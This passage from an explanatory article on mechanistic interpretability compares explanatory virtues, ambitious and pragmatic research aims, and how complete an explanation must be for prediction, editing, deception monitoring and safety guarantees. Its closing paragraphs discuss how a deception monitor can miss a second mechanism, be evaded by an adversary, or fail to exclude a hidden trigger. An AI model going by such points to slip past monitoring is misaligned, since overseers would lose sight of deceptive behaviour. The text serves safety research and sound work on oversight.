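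The checklist also shows differences between the newer results that the scores in the table do not measure, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi did not assess those results. The bracket circuit was fruitful, because it predicted failures that nobody had looked for. Parameter decomposition is meant to unify explanations, since they all draw on the same 9,972 parts. Attribution graphs share a dictionary of latents across prompts, but each graph is a separate explanation.

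Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate a complete printout of a network's computation as fully accurate and causally detailed, but not as simple, unifying or fruitful. These explanatory virtues can conflict, and the framework has no rule for weighing them against each other. Researchers can use it to identify what a method has failed to check, but not to decide how complete an explanation has to be.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

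Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to close these gaps. Ambitious interpretability aims at complete understanding. Gao and colleagues ultimately want to "fully understand the computations of a model mechanistically". Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain small parts separately and combine the explanations until they understand "the entire network as a whole". They think people need this understanding to design networks with desired qualities.

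Pragmatic interpretability means judging an explanation by what people can do with it. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to this approach. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define pragmatic utility as being "useful on some downstream task of interest" and count it as a kind of fruitfulness. Researchers have tested SAEs on downstream tasks such as removing knowledge from a model and building robust classifiers.

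One argument for pragmatism is that progress towards complete explanations has been slow. The best decomposition of a small language model recovers about a tenth of its training when only the important parts are active, and the models people most want to understand are far larger. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole ambitious programme. Another argument is that a practical test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves with an explanation that merely sounds right.

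The argument for ambitious work is that practical tests cover only the tasks someone thought of, so an explanation can be useful on all of them and still omit a hidden trigger. Ambitious work has also produced practical results. For example, researchers found the failures on long lists by asking how a circuit worked rather than by trying to improve a score.

The two sides are closer in practice than their aims suggest, because both keep full understanding as the goal but base how much of it they need for now on the intended use. Gao and colleagues propose to make large models manageable by "seeking to understand less", for instance by explaining only how a model behaves on tasks that involve deception. Bushnaq and colleagues would decide how robust an explanation must be based on the ablations people expect to perform.

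### How much completeness each use needs

A rule with high fidelity is enough to predict a model's outputs on familiar inputs. To predict outputs on unfamiliar inputs, an explanation must also include the steps those inputs will affect, but not the whole mechanism. The bracket circuit omitted over a thousand connections and still predicted the failures on long lists, because it included the averaging step. Predicting how often such failures occur is harder, since the omitted connections might prevent some of them.

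Editing a model requires knowing what a part does and what else depends on it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed a single part of their model so that it would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects in the text near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked an easy case. An incomplete explanation can therefore be good enough for an edit if someone measures the side effects afterwards, but training may work better with enough examples.

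A monitor for deception can ignore most of a model, such as how it closes brackets, but it must cover every mechanism by which the model could deceive. If it covers only one, a second could go unnoticed. GPT-2, for example, has backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Monitoring therefore requires a complete explanation of one behaviour, or at least a reliable estimate of how often the monitor misses it. An estimate from ordinary inputs won't be enough if somebody is trying to evade the monitor.

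A safety guarantee is the most demanding use of an explanation, because it has to limit the worst case over inputs that nobody has tried. None of the results for language models provides such a limit. The collapse of the parameter decomposition shows that parts which look unimportant one by one can be decisive in combination. The attacker altered the model's weights and not its input, so the collapse doesn't prove that some text would make the original model fail. But a guarantee would have to rule out every input that could have a similar effect.
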